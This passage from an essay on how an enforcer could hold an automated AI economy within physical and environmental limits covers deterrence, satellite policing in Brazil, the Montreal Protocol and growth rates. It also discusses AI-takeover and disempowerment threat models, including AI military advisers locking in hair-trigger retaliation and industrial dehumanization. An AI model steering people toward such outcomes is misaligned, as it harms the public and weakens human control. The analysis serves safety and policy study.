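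The main drawback of an enforcer that ignores later instructions is that its founders also have to get the limits right. Scientists set the safe amount of untested chemicals at zero in 2023, and three years later other scientists called that unworkable. If such an enforcer had been given the 2023 limit, it would now be closing down much of the chemical industry.

A temporary mandate would reduce this risk. Finke recommends a fixed period for an AI treaty, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. An enforcer's founders could similarly give it power to act alone for, say, five years, while a scientific body revised the limits. Companies would try to influence the renewal, and some might build up capacity to use once the mandate ran out. If the members did not agree to renew it, the safer default would be to keep the existing limits but end the enforcer's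 power to act without permission.

### Would leaders act to save their own lives?

If people direct the enforcer, they must be willing to act. In the comments on Critch's 2021 post, Carl Shulman argued that government leaders would be. He assumed that alignment works at least well enough that a government's own AI does not blatantly lie about a coming catastrophe. Advisers in every major power would then tell their leaders that unregulated havens for AI, or a war between the powers, could kill everyone, including the leaders themselves.

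Shulman thought the powers that mattered were few enough to reach an agreement and strong enough to impose it. They already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons. He compared their motive to the one that has kept nuclear states from destroying one another. He thought climate policy was a poor comparison because it asks leaders to sacrifice largely for the good of others.

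The nuclear record supports him to some extent. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. NPT members later accepted inspections by an international agency, which gave outsiders more control than any earlier voluntary agreement had. So fear can make governments give up some sovereignty. But the treaty opened for signature in 1968, six years after the crisis, which is a long delay for leaders who had faced the danger directly.

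Another participant in the discussion drew hope from the number of nuclear near misses, reasoning that if the world came close to war so many times and always stopped short, some strong pressure must be holding it back. That may be true, but the record is weaker evidence than it seems, because if one of the near misses had led to war, there might be nobody left to count them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also gets weaker as the harm gets slower. A nuclear war could kill a president within an hour, but an aquifer takes years to empty, and a president could get water from elsewhere. The leaders of rich countries would be among the last people to go hungry or breathe bad air, so they might not fear for their own lives, as Shulman's argument requires, until the damage was far advanced. Acting earlier would cost less, but leaders would probably feel little personal danger at that stage,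 as with climate change.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could deal with such problems as they emerge. They probably could for many types of local damage, since a government that loses one river has a good reason to protect the next. But waiting for the problem to emerge would not work for a persistent chemical that had already spread everywhere by the time anyone fell ill.

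### Steps too small to notice

In reply to Shulman, Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures will each gradually give up control over their technology, and over the safety of what it does in the economy, until people die out without having chosen to. He put the chance that a single AI power takes over the world at no more than about 3 per cent. He had lowered both figures over the previous three years because researchers were discussing such risks more openly and governments were putting pressure on the industry.

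In a separate exchange with Christiano, Critch explained why the leaders in Shulman's account might never meet to strike their bargain. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A group forms within A that cares more about efficient business than about those values. Its companies automate faster, and A begins to outgrow B.

By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders have too little power left to restrain the group, so B lets a similar group grow at home to keep up. The change is never large enough at any point to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it. The AI systems in this story do what their owners want, but the owners no longer care much about keeping people alive.

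Suppose governments call an emergency meeting only if safety standards fall by more than 5 per cent in a year. If standards fall by 4 per cent every year, nobody calls a meeting, and after 20 years more than half the original protection is gone.

Christiano was not convinced that the ruthless group would win, arguing that people who care about human welfare can also invest their money and gain influence. Critch answered that the easiest way for these people to gain influence would often be to copy the ruthless companies or invest in them. He added that the ruthless companies would share a simple goal, and cited a suggestion by the writer Wei Dai that groups with the same values cooperate better than groups with mixed ones.

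Christiano objected that this didn't fit the production web, whose companies compete. An American manufacturer that gave its best methods to a Chinese rival would lose business, so competition would eliminate that kind of generosity. Critch said that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained. Christiano's argument seems stronger on this point, because companies with kinder owners could make the same deal.

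Small steps remain a problem even if nobody conspires, but a fixed limit on a physical quantity deals with them fairly well. Waste heat that reaches 1 watt per square metre triggers the same response whether it got there in one jump or in a hundred small increases. Governments are much more likely to drift on things that no instrument measures, such as how closely a board supervises its AI chief executive, or how much power the director still has to enforce the limit once someone reaches it.

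### Advisers who forecast badly

Shulman accepted that, even with aligned AI advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Another participant described how this could happen without anyone knowingly taking such a risk. In this scenario, leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be good at them. The systems commit their countries to hair-trigger retaliation, tell the leaders what they have done, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy. Something then triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

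One reply was that leaders were unlikely to hand such decisions over completely to AI systems that were so bad at making them. An AI powerful enough to take charge of nuclear weapons should be at least passable at forecasting whether doing so would end in disaster. Bargaining might still break down, but the AI advisers should have given realistic odds beforehand.

The participant who had raised the objection was less sure. Leaders might see an AI system beat people at many other tasks and assume it was good at this one too, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Rivalry could push leaders to use the system before anyone had tested it properly. Once a war had started, they might be afraid to take back control in case the delay helped the enemy.

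An environmental adviser could fail in the same way, for example by wrongly assuring a minister that an aquifer will last another 40 years. It would be easier to test than a military one, because it could make monthly forecasts about rivers, harvests and groundwater. A director could compare these with what happened and stop listening to advisers with a poor record. But a good record in ordinary years is weak evidence that an adviser would predict a collapse that has never happened before. Fixed limits help here too, because they apply even when the adviser predicts no danger.

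### Leaders who would accept replacement

Shulman's argument depends on leaders wanting to prevent the outcome once they hear an accurate warning. Critch (2024) argued in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that some powerful people will not mind it.

He put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15 per cent. He gave a 35 per cent chance to extinction after people lose control of one of the first AI systems with human-level general abilities. He gave a 50 per cent chance to what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which people keep control at first but gradually cede the economy to machines, and then die from pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. The two outcomes don't overlap, so if the world avoids the first, his figures imply a 77 per cent chance of the second (50 out of 65). He expected people's fate to be settled mostly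 in the 2030s, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

These are personal judgements, and far gloomier than his 2021 estimate of at least 10 per cent. His main reason is that he expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate the replacement of humanity, and to grow more powerful as the economy shifts towards machines. Some would care only about their own projects or their own tribe. Others hate what people have done to the planet, or think of AI systems as humanity's children. He estimated that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, are willing to accept human extinction for other goals.

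That estimate comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues. This is some evidence, but people say things in conversation that they would never act on, and developers may be quite unlike presidents. If such a person did reach high office, aligned advisers would be no protection, because an intent-aligned AI could warn the leader accurately and then help carry out the plan.

A reader of the post replied that people who strongly oppose extinction hold the large majority of economic and political power. The bottleneck would then be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and that a particular policy would prevent it. AI could help them agree on both points faster, and a decline that took many years would leave time to use it.

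The director's voting rule determines whether a majority of leaders is enough to issue an order. The table shows the chance that at least one leader blocks an order if each has a veto and decides independently.

| Leaders with a veto | Each has a 1% chance of refusing | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 15 | 14% | 54% | 79% |
| 193 (every UN member) | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

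Real leaders do not decide independently, and they have many ordinary reasons to refuse, such as campaign donors who own the factories. The comparison between voting rules still holds. If nine votes out of fifteen were enough and nobody had a veto, blocking an order would take seven refusals. If each member independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, that would happen about once in 3,000 votes. The 2021 climate resolution, which received twelve votes, would have passed under this rule.

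Critch's remedy is to build up industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. Their owners would have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. Critch has a stake in this conclusion because he founded a healthcare company, but an enforcer's director would find it easier to close a polluting plant with the support of farmers and hospitals. One reader asked how people could keep that influence once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must keep some power over the economy to survive.

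### Countries that attract automated companies

A director may also hold back for fear that the factories will move. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a version of the production web, labeled 1c, in which countries that use looser rules to attract automated companies see exports boom, and their citizens get more goods and services. The stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance.

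Even if nobody in those countries wants a disaster, a finance minister may see a neighbour growing faster and ask why the local rules are so strict. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* raises a similar concern that pausing large AI training runs only in the West could drive AI development into jurisdictions with looser rules.

How fast the strict countries would lose ground depends on what protection costs them. In his exchange with Critch, Christiano compared an average investor who saves 99 per cent of income with one who saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest on keeping people safe and comfortable. He said the second investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the whole economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to savings, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his point stronger. But if looking after people took half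 of the second investor's income, that investor's share would shrink to about 1 per cent of its original size.

An economy that grows 10,000-fold doubles a little over 13 times. If energy use grew as much, waste heat would pass every survival threshold in Balbi and Lingam's work before the economy reached that size. Strict countries with modest costs would therefore reach the physical limits long before competition made those countries irrelevant. They would still be strong enough to act, though their governments might not believe it while factories were leaving.

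A coalition can make leaving less attractive in several ways. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals it controlled with countries that had not joined, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. It also set up a fund to help poorer members pay to comply. The European Union now applies a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, which reduces the advantage of making them where emissions are free. A coalition could similarly admit products from automated factories only if inspectors could check the plants.

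These measures work only while the companies need the coalition's customers, materials or chips. A finished production web would need none of them, so trade pressure is most effective early on, when it seems least justified. It would be better for a coalition to agree on the rules for market access before any country gets rich from breaking them, because a country that has done so will have something to offer the others.

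Competition does not always lower standards. Critch cites policy research which found that in some industries standards rose or settled in the middle. A country with clean water and reliable inspections might attract people, and companies that need people, but it would have much less to offer a company that needs neither.

### Who pays for the sensors

A director that doesn't want to act can stop collecting the evidence, which is easier than defying it. In March 2025 the US State Department stopped publishing air-quality readings from its embassies and consulates, citing a lack of funds. Some of those monitors had given people in other countries figures their own governments could not adjust.

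The White House then proposed a 2026 budget that would have ended funding for the government laboratory behind the Mauna Loa measurements, which helped to expose the illegal CFC-11. It also proposed shutting down two working NASA instruments that measure carbon dioxide from space. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending greenhouse-gas reporting for most of the large industrial sites required to report. Congress acted as a check on the president by rejecting many of the cuts to science when it passed the 2026 budget, but a different Congress could have approved them.

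In October 2025 the European Parliament approved the EU's first law on monitoring soil health but rejected a proposed law on monitoring forests. Opponents saw the forest law as a burden on landowners and an intrusion on national powers. The satellites and methods for monitoring forests already existed, and the two votes depended on what members wanted to know and who would bear the burden of collecting it.

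England's Environment Agency may find many more waste crimes with machine learning, but ministers will still set its budget and decide how many inspectors can follow up on the results.

An enforcer with much better AI would still depend on the same kind of decision. If one government paid for its sensors, that government could end the monitoring by cutting the funding, without repealing any limit. Several countries could pay into a fund years in advance and run overlapping networks, so that no single budget vote would end the measurements. They could also publish the raw readings, so that universities and other governments could keep looking for violations after whoever directs the enforcer had lost interest.

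## Stopping a violator

A director that has decided to act still has to make the operator obey. The table lists the main means from least to most forceful. Each step up takes more power and gives the violator more reason to fight back.

| Means | What the enforcer needs | How an automated firm could resist | How a state could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A contact who can fix the problem | Ignore it, or use it to learn what the sensors can see | Promise to investigate |
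| Fine | A court with power over the firm's assets | Own very little, or appeal for years | Refuse to collect it |
| Loss of market access | Buyers, banks and customs officers who can recognise the firm's goods | Relabel the goods, or sell only to other automated firms | Trade with countries outside the coalition |
| Cutting off power or supplies | Control of the grid or the suppliers | Generate its own power and stockpile parts | Supply the firm itself |
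| Seizure | Officers who can enter the site and hold it | Defend the site, or run its software elsewhere | Keep the officers out |
| Physical attack | Weapons that can get through, and a willingness to risk war | Bury its plants or spread them out | Shoot back |

Cutting the power is the quickest way to stop a factory without entering it, and an automated plant has no workers who could carry on by hand. But a firm with its own solar panels and batteries doesn't need the grid. Cutting off the supply of parts takes longer, because a firm with 90 days of spares can keep running until they run out.

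Seizing or bombing a plant has a different weakness. It deprives the violator of the buildings and machines, but copies of the AI that ran the plant may already be directing another one. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq then built a larger, secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Milder means of enforcement depend on stronger ones. A firm pays a fine largely because officers can take its property if it doesn't. An enforcer could hardly threaten to attack a state with nuclear weapons, so it would have to rely mostly on trade measures and persuasion.

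### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of deterrence in 1968. A violator that cares only about money will obey if

p × F > G

A penalty can deter a violator if pF > G, where p is the chance that the enforcer catches and penalizes the violator, F is the penalty and G is what the violator gains. Suppose a chemical firm can save 10 million dollars by pouring its solvent into a river. If the enforcer catches half of violators, a fine of just over 20 million dollars is enough. If it catches one in 20, the fine has to exceed 200 million dollars.

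The firm can't lose more than it owns, however. The table assumes that everything it owns is worth 50 million dollars.

| Chance of a penalty | Fine needed to deter (million dollars) | Largest expected loss for this firm (million dollars) | Does it obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 20 | 25 | Yes |
| 20% | Over 50 | 10 | Breaks even |
| 10% | Over 100 | 5 | No |
| 5% | Over 200 | 2.5 | No |
| 1% | Over 1,000 | 0.5 | No |

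If the chance of a penalty is below 20 per cent, no fine deters this firm, however large a fine the law sets. An automated firm could deliberately make the problem worse by renting its machines and paying out its profits every evening. If it kept only 2 million dollars, it would gain from the violation even if the enforcer caught it every time.

The director could require a deposit before the plant opens, or make the owners and lenders liable too. If the chance of a penalty is one in 20, the deposit would have to exceed 200 million dollars to deter a violation that gains the firm 10 million. Large firms might be able to afford that, but most small firms, including honest ones, could not.

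Delay also shrinks the penalty. A firm that doubles its money every year can cover a $200 million fine due in six years by setting aside about $3 million today. Tracing the illegal CFC-11 took roughly six years.

An AI-run firm would probably judge more accurately than a human manager whether a violation is profitable. If the penalty is adequate, the firm will see that obeying is more profitable, but a director can't rely on bluffing. A firm that already expects to lose everything has no financial reason to stop at one violation.

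### Why some harm has to be prevented

Even a penalty that satisfies the condition won't prevent every accident, miscalculation or violation by an owner who doesn't care about money. If 10,000 firms each have a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking a limit each year, the enforcer should expect about ten violations annually. A river may recover from ten spills, particularly if the fines pay for the cleanup.

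Even a single release of an engineered organism that spreads by itself may do unacceptable harm. To keep the yearly chance of any release below 1 per cent, each of the 10,000 firms would have to keep its own chance to about one in a million. No schedule of fines can plausibly achieve that. Fines also can't repair the damage, because there might be no survivors to collect them and no firm owns enough to pay for a lost ecosystem.

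The enforcer therefore has to control such activities before they start. It could require a licence, withhold an essential input until inspectors approve the process, or keep a way to switch the plant off. Fines can be enough for harm that people can undo or pay for, but for anything worse they can at most supplement these controls.

### Policing the Amazon with satellites

Brazil provides the best evidence on what enforcement adds to detection. In 2004 it launched DETER, a system that compares successive satellite images of the same place and sends the coordinates of newly cleared forest to Ibama, the federal environmental police. Officers visit the site and can fine the people responsible, ban use of the land, or seize and destroy equipment.

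Before DETER, Ibama relied on its own intelligence and a telephone hotline, and officers often arrived too late to impose the harshest penalties. For example, they can destroy a tractor only if they find it at the site, and few people leave an expensive machine behind after clearing the land.

It is hard to measure how much the policing helps because officers go where the clearing is worst, so a simple comparison of fines and clearing finds almost no relationship. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) gets around this by using cloud cover. DETER can't see through clouds, so a cloudy municipality gets fewer alerts and visits for reasons unrelated to how much forest people are clearing.

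The study followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016 and measured police presence by the number of deforestation fines. It used a separate yearly survey with sharper images to measure the area cleared, and adjusted for rainfall, temperature and crop prices. When cloud cover rose by 10 percentage points, fines fell by 5.6 per cent. The study estimated that a 50 per cent increase in enforcement reduced clearing the following year by 25 per cent.

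Two checks support policing as the link between clouds and clearing, rather than some other effect of clouds, such as keeping people indoors. Cloud cover in later years didn't predict clearing, and before DETER existed, cloudy years were not followed by more clearing. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, since the margin of error runs from about 2 to 48 per cent.

In a simulation by Assunção and colleagues, the Amazon without any enforcement lost 338,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years, compared with 69,500 in reality. With enforcement as it was before DETER, it would have lost 279,000. These totals are rough at best, because they extrapolate from the effects of modest changes in policing to a world with far less of it.

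The policing still looks cheap. The police and the space agency together cost 6.85 billion dollars over the period. Based on the simulation, that is 69 cents for each tonne of carbon dioxide they kept out of the air. If the simulation overstates the benefit tenfold, the cost is still only about 7 dollars a tonne.

The study doesn't show whether people stopped clearing because they feared punishment or because they had lost their tractors. Offenders rarely pay the fines, so the seizures and land bans probably caused much of the decline in clearing. If so, enforcers should target violators' equipment as well as their money.

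An earlier version of the study, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (2019), found no sign that the clearing had moved to neighbouring areas. This is encouraging, but an automated factory, unlike land, might be moved to escape enforcement.

### Alerts that nobody has to act on

Many countries receive similar alerts but lack Brazil's policing. Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues studied the GLAD alerts, which report tree cover loss and are free to anyone, in *Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*. They used a random sample of one-kilometre squares of forest in 22 tropical countries to test whether clearing fell once alerts became available, and whether it fell where somebody had subscribed to them.

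Making the alerts available made no significant difference on its own. In Africa, forest that a subscriber was watching had an 18 per cent lower probability of loss than the 2011–2016 average. The researchers found no robust effect in Asia or South America. According to a summary by the University of Maryland, the reduction in Africa saved about 495 square kilometres of forest a year, with a climate benefit worth between 149 and 696 million dollars. The researchers left out subscriptions from academics, from staff of the organisation behind the alerts, and for areas too large for anyone to patrol.

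The effect in Africa was larger in protected areas and concessions, where somebody already had the authority to act. But subscribers were not a random group, and some might have protected their forest anyway.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses satellites and AI to find large methane leaks. The system alerts the government and the operator, but it can't fine anyone or close a valve. By June 2026 it had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, and only 13 per cent had received a response (UNEP, 2026).

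Even that figure overstates the action taken, because a response only means that somebody investigated and reported back. Still, the rate had risen from 1 per cent by late 2025, as Global Issues reported in *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025).

The low rate is striking because many leaks need only simple repairs that cost little or nothing. One alert led Algeria to fix a leak that had lasted for decades, with a short-term climate benefit equal to taking half a million cars off the road each year. If operators often ignore warnings about leaks that cost almost nothing to fix, an enforcer can expect very little from warning a firm to do something that would put it out of business.

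By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major methane sources in 13 countries, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). Thirteen countries were answering at least 80 per cent of their alerts, and nine of those answered every one. UNEP wants to help other countries reach 80 per cent by 2030. It gave no new worldwide response rate, so 13 per cent remains the latest figure. The successes suggest that the satellites are good enough and that results depend mostly on whether a government follows up.

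### Banning the use of land from a desk

Ibama no longer has to visit every farm before imposing an embargo, which bans the owner from using the cleared area. Its staff compare satellite images of cleared land with clearing permit records, as Folhapress explains in *Câmara aprova urgência de projeto para barrar operações do Ibama* (2026), and impose an embargo if they find no permit. The owner can have it lifted by proving that an authority had allowed the clearing.

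In one operation in 2025, Ibama embargoed 70,000 hectares on 5,000 farms in five states. If a team could visit two farms a day, visiting all 5,000 would have taken 2,500 team-days, not counting travel between remote farms.

An embargo can remove the reason for cutting down trees, though it can't bring them back. Most people who clear the Amazon want pasture, crops or a claim to the land, and they can't easily carry any of these away. The land therefore acts as a deposit they stand to lose, which an automated firm with rented machines would lack.

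Clearing in the Amazon fell by 41.8 per cent in the latest yearly survey, to the lowest rate on record, according to *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica* from INPE, Brazil's space research institute. The embargoes may have helped, but in Correio Braziliense's *Desmatamento segue em queda no país* (2026), one environmental engineer also credits education and foreign buyers who insist on goods produced without deforestation.

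The ecologist Marcelo Dutra da Silva warns in the same article that ending illegal clearing will be much harder than continuing the decline. Organised criminals and land-grabbers do a growing share of the remaining clearing, in remote places where operations cost more. An enforcer should expect the same difficulty, since the violators who are easiest to stop usually give up first.

Despite the method's success, Brazil's lower house passed a bill on 20 May 2026 that would forbid embargoes based only on remote detection and require the authorities to notify the owner first. Marussa Boldrin, who reported on the bill to the house, said farmers were waking up to find their land embargoed without an inspection or a chance to defend themselves, according to O Liberal's *Câmara aprova projeto de lei que proíbe embargo ambiental*. Some could no longer get farm loans. The environment ministry opposed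 the bill, which then went to the Senate.

A farmer whose valid permit is missing from the database loses income while sorting it out, but a bill requiring a visit to every farm would take away most of the speed that satellites provide. Prior notice does little harm when the trees are already down and the embargo only stops the owner from profiting, but it does much more when tractors are still at work, because the owner has time to finish clearing.

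### What the Montreal Protocol combined

The Montreal Protocol relied much less on force. It made obeying cheaper than refusing, using trade restrictions, money and substitutes together.

The ban on trade with non-members covered only the chemicals at first, but members later extended it to products containing them, such as refrigerators. Every country eventually joined.

Since the early 1990s, richer members have paid into a fund that covers poorer members' extra costs, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. When a member falls behind, a committee first asks for an explanation and a plan. It can then recommend help, a formal caution, or the loss of treaty privileges, including the right to trade in the chemicals.

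Russia tested this system in the mid-1990s, when it said it could not stop producing the chemicals on time. The other members restricted its exports of them, and foreign donors paid to close its plants, which shut in 2000. Either measure alone might not have worked.

All this was practical because substitutes existed, so people could keep their refrigerators. But many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well.

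A director could copy most of this arrangement for a minor product of an AI economy, such as a toxic solvent. Copying it would be much harder for an activity central to that economy, such as using land and energy to run more machines.

Trade restrictions would work only while the firms still needed outsiders. Advanced chips are the most promising target, because few companies can make them.

Paying firms not to expand would cost the fund much more than paying them to refit refrigerator factories. Refitting a factory has a fairly definite cost, but the cost of not expanding is all the profit the expansion would have earned. If the economy doubled every year, the payments would have to double too. Firms could also threaten to expand just to be paid for stopping.

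Machines could use desert instead of farmland, and perhaps seawater instead of river water, but no similar substitution would avoid waste heat on Earth. Moving the machines into space would keep their heat away from people, but firms would move them voluntarily only if that were cheaper than staying, which would require a heat limit that could already be enforced.

### Closing the wrong plant

A false alarm does little harm if the enforcer sends a letter, but a lot if it closes a waterworks. People can survive only a few days without drinking water. In an aluminium smelter, a power cut of several hours can let the molten metal solidify and wreck the production line, and that damage remains after the enforcer admits its mistake.

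Acting on a correct alarm can be just as dangerous as acting on a false one. Roughly half the world's people eat food that depends on synthetic fertiliser, so a director that closed the fertiliser plants for breaching the nitrogen boundary would cause a famine.

The evidence therefore has to match the cost of being wrong. Closing a plant makes sense if

q × H > (1 − q) × C

where q is the probability that the plant is really breaking the limit, H is the harm that closure would prevent and C is the cost of closing an innocent plant. Take the earlier example of an AI system that screens a million factories, of which 100 are violators. It catches 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The table adds two further checks with the same accuracy.

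| Checks passed | Violators on the list | Innocent plants on the list | Chance that a listed plant is guilty | Harm that justifies closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | Over 105 times C |
| Two | 90 | 100 | 47% | Over 1.1 times C |
| Three | 86 | 1 | 99% | Over 0.01 times C |

Requiring near-certainty lets 14 of the 100 violators escape. The checks also have to make different mistakes. If a satellite flags a plant because nearby hot springs look like waste heat, a second satellite will probably flag it too, but an inspector with a thermometer will not.

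The order of the checks determines how much human review is possible. If a team needs two days at each site, 200 teams would take about 100 working days to visit the 10,094 plants on the first list. If an automated check with a different kind of sensor comes first, only 190 plants remain, and 20 teams could visit them all in 19 working days.

Reviewers could work faster by staying in the office and reading a case file the AI prepared. At ten minutes per file, ten people would get through the first list in about a month. But ten minutes is barely enough to read the AI's summary, so most reviewers would approve whatever the AI recommended.

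When even 19 days is too long to wait, the enforcer can start with a reversible step, such as freezing expansion or limiting the plant to its present output while people check the evidence. The freeze could lapse after, say, three days unless a named official confirmed it. A process that uses engineered organisms should stay shut until an official allows it to restart.

Where people depend on a plant, the director could also appoint a temporary manager to keep it running within the limit. This takes preparation, because somebody has to know how to operate the plant without the AI that normally runs it. Spare capacity and stockpiles would also reduce the harm from a mistaken closure. For example, a city with two waterworks could still supply some water if the director wrongly closed one.

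Violators would have reason to exploit this caution. A firm could put its most harmful process inside the plant that supplies a city's electricity. It could also set off hundreds of false alarms at its rivals' factories to keep inspectors busy elsewhere and make the public lose patience with the enforcer. Fining firms for deliberate false alarms would discourage some of them, though the firms responsible could be hard to catch.

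Honest owners also need protection from the enforcer's mistakes. The director could compensate owners for every wrongful closure from its own budget, so that it has a reason to check carefully and owners have less reason to fight the whole system. It could also publish how many of its orders it later had to withdraw. In Brazil, such a figure for the satellite embargoes would give the Senate better evidence than farmers' complaints and the ministry's assurances.

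## How far the enforcer must surpass the economy it watches

An enforcer can stop a harmful factory in time only if it reacts faster than the harm grows, understands what the factory is doing, and can overpower whoever wants to keep it open. Its capability margin, or how far it exceeds the actors it watches, therefore has separate parts for speed, knowledge and physical power. For example, a coalition with the world's strongest army could still learn about a toxic compound ten years too late to prevent the harm.

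### How harm grows during a delay

Suppose a harmful activity doubles every T years. It is twice its original size after T years and four times its original size after 2T. After a response lag of L years, it has grown by a factor of

2^(L/T)

Illegal CFC-11 emissions took about six years to trace, so six years is a realistic lag for present methods. If an illegal activity doubles every 20 years, roughly the pace of today's world economy, it grows by 23 per cent in that time. If it doubles every 5 years, it grows 2.3-fold, and if it doubles every year, it grows 64-fold.

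Whether a 64-fold increase is a disaster depends on how small the activity was to begin with. Let M be the dangerous level divided by the level at which the violation starts. The harm stays below the dangerous level as long as 2^(L/T) is less than M, so the longest tolerable lag is

L = T × log₂(M)

Here log₂(M) is the number of doublings between the start of the violation and the danger. For example, suppose a river can take 100 tonnes of a solvent a year before its fish die. If a factory starts by releasing 1 tonne a year and the amount doubles every year, it takes 6.6 doublings to reach the limit, so a lag of six years is just short enough. If the factory starts at 10 tonnes, it takes only 3.3 doublings, and after six years it would be releasing 640 tonnes a year.

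| Doubling time | Growth in six years | Longest lag if M = 10 | Longest lag if M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.2-fold | 66 years | 133 years |
| 5 years | 2.3-fold | 17 years | 33 years |
| 1 year | 64-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 6 months | 4,096-fold | 20 months | 3.3 years |

The same improvement in sensors gains the enforcer less time in a faster-growing economy. If better sensors detect a violation at a tenth of the size, the enforcer catches it 3.3 doublings earlier. That is 66 years if the activity doubles every 20 years, but only 20 months if it doubles every six months.

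An error in the doubling time can also make the enforcer far too slow. Suppose a director assumes a doubling time of one year and an M of 100, and builds an enforcer that takes 6.6 years to respond. If the true doubling time is six months, the activity grows 10,000-fold before it stops, reaching 100 times the dangerous level.

For a chemical that persists, the total released matters more than the yearly rate. When an activity has doubled steadily for a long time, about half of everything it ever released came out during the latest doubling. Stopping it one doubling earlier would therefore halve the pollution left behind.

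### How fast an automated economy could grow

The formulas need an accurate doubling time to be useful, but estimates for a fully automated economy vary enormously. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, estimates about a year, based on how long a dollar of machinery and buildings takes to produce another dollar's worth.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. From these he calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work and companies reinvested everything they produced. He assumes American production methods and no new technology beyond that needed to replace the workers.

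The calculation depends on robots being cheap compared with what they produce. A robot that costs 30,000 dollars and works around the clock, replacing labour worth 30 dollars an hour, pays for itself in about six weeks. Growth then depends mainly on how quickly steelworks, power stations and machine shops can produce more of themselves.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds more expensive mining, a partial move away from fossil fuels, and construction delays. With these included, the economy doubles every 9 to 14 months, or every 1.2 to 2.2 years if people also consume a substantial share of the output. In the third part, Binder lets companies redesign production for cheap robot labour, for example by leaving out offices and building machines that wear out sooner. His central estimate of the doubling time then falls to between 4 and 8 months.

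Some readers think the economy could double even faster. One proposed making the machines a fifth of their normal size, since many industrial processes run faster at smaller scales, and calculated a doubling time of about five weeks. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days, and suggested growing robots from similar living material. Nobody has built either kind of economy, so these figures are much more speculative than Binder's.

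| Assumption | Doubling time | Longest tolerable lag if M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, people consume part of the output | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 4 to 7 years |
| Full automation, companies reinvest everything | 9 to 14 months | 2.5 to 4 years |
| Production redesigned for robots | 4 to 8 months | 13 to 27 months |
| Machines a fifth of normal size | 5 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Machines that multiply like fruit flies | 1 to 3 days | 3 to 10 days |

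Most economists think AI will add a few percentage points to growth at most. Binder says these forecasts implicitly assume that AI will not automate everything, and he accepts that this assumption may be right. The economists Trammell and Korinek, who take full automation seriously, find that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not.

A more specific objection to fast growth is that mines take years to open. New ones typically need about 1.8 years of planning and 2.6 years of construction, after a decade or more of exploration. One answer is that an economy can open many mines at once, so an industry that doubled every year could build eight times as many in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works for known deposits but does less to shorten the search for new ones. However, Binder thinks known minerals would support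 an economy far larger than today's.

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. In a production web the buyers would be other factories, and governments might also buy weapons without limit. The reader replied that these were rather special cases. That is a fair criticism of the idea that rapid growth is inevitable, but an enforcer is meant to deal with such cases.

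The economy would also take time to speed up. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again, so an enforcer would probably have several years of warning. But a single harmful industry can grow much faster than the economy as a whole, because it can buy machines and power from other industries. The director should therefore watch the doubling time of each activity as well as that of the whole economy.

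### Slowing growth with a waiting period

Construction delays limit growth in a way that a director could use deliberately. Let g₀ be the value of new equipment that factories produce each year, as a multiple of their own value. If each new piece of equipment takes d years to start work, the growth rate g satisfies

g = g₀ × e^(−g × d)

Suppose factories produce twice their own value every year. With no delay, the economy doubles every 4.2 months. With a six-month delay it doubles every 7.3 months, and with a one-year delay, every 9.8 months.

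The effect is greater in faster economies. Factories ten times as productive could double every 13 days if new equipment started work immediately. With a mandatory wait of one year, doubling would take nearly four months. A director that couldn't speed up its enforcer could instead slow the economy by keeping every new plant switched off for a year after construction.

The wait would delay hospitals and water treatment plants too, so the director would need exemptions, and companies would try to qualify for them. It also wouldn't apply to plants already running. But it would leave time for tests, and inspectors can check whether a new plant is switched on without understanding what it makes.

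### Where the enforcer can know less

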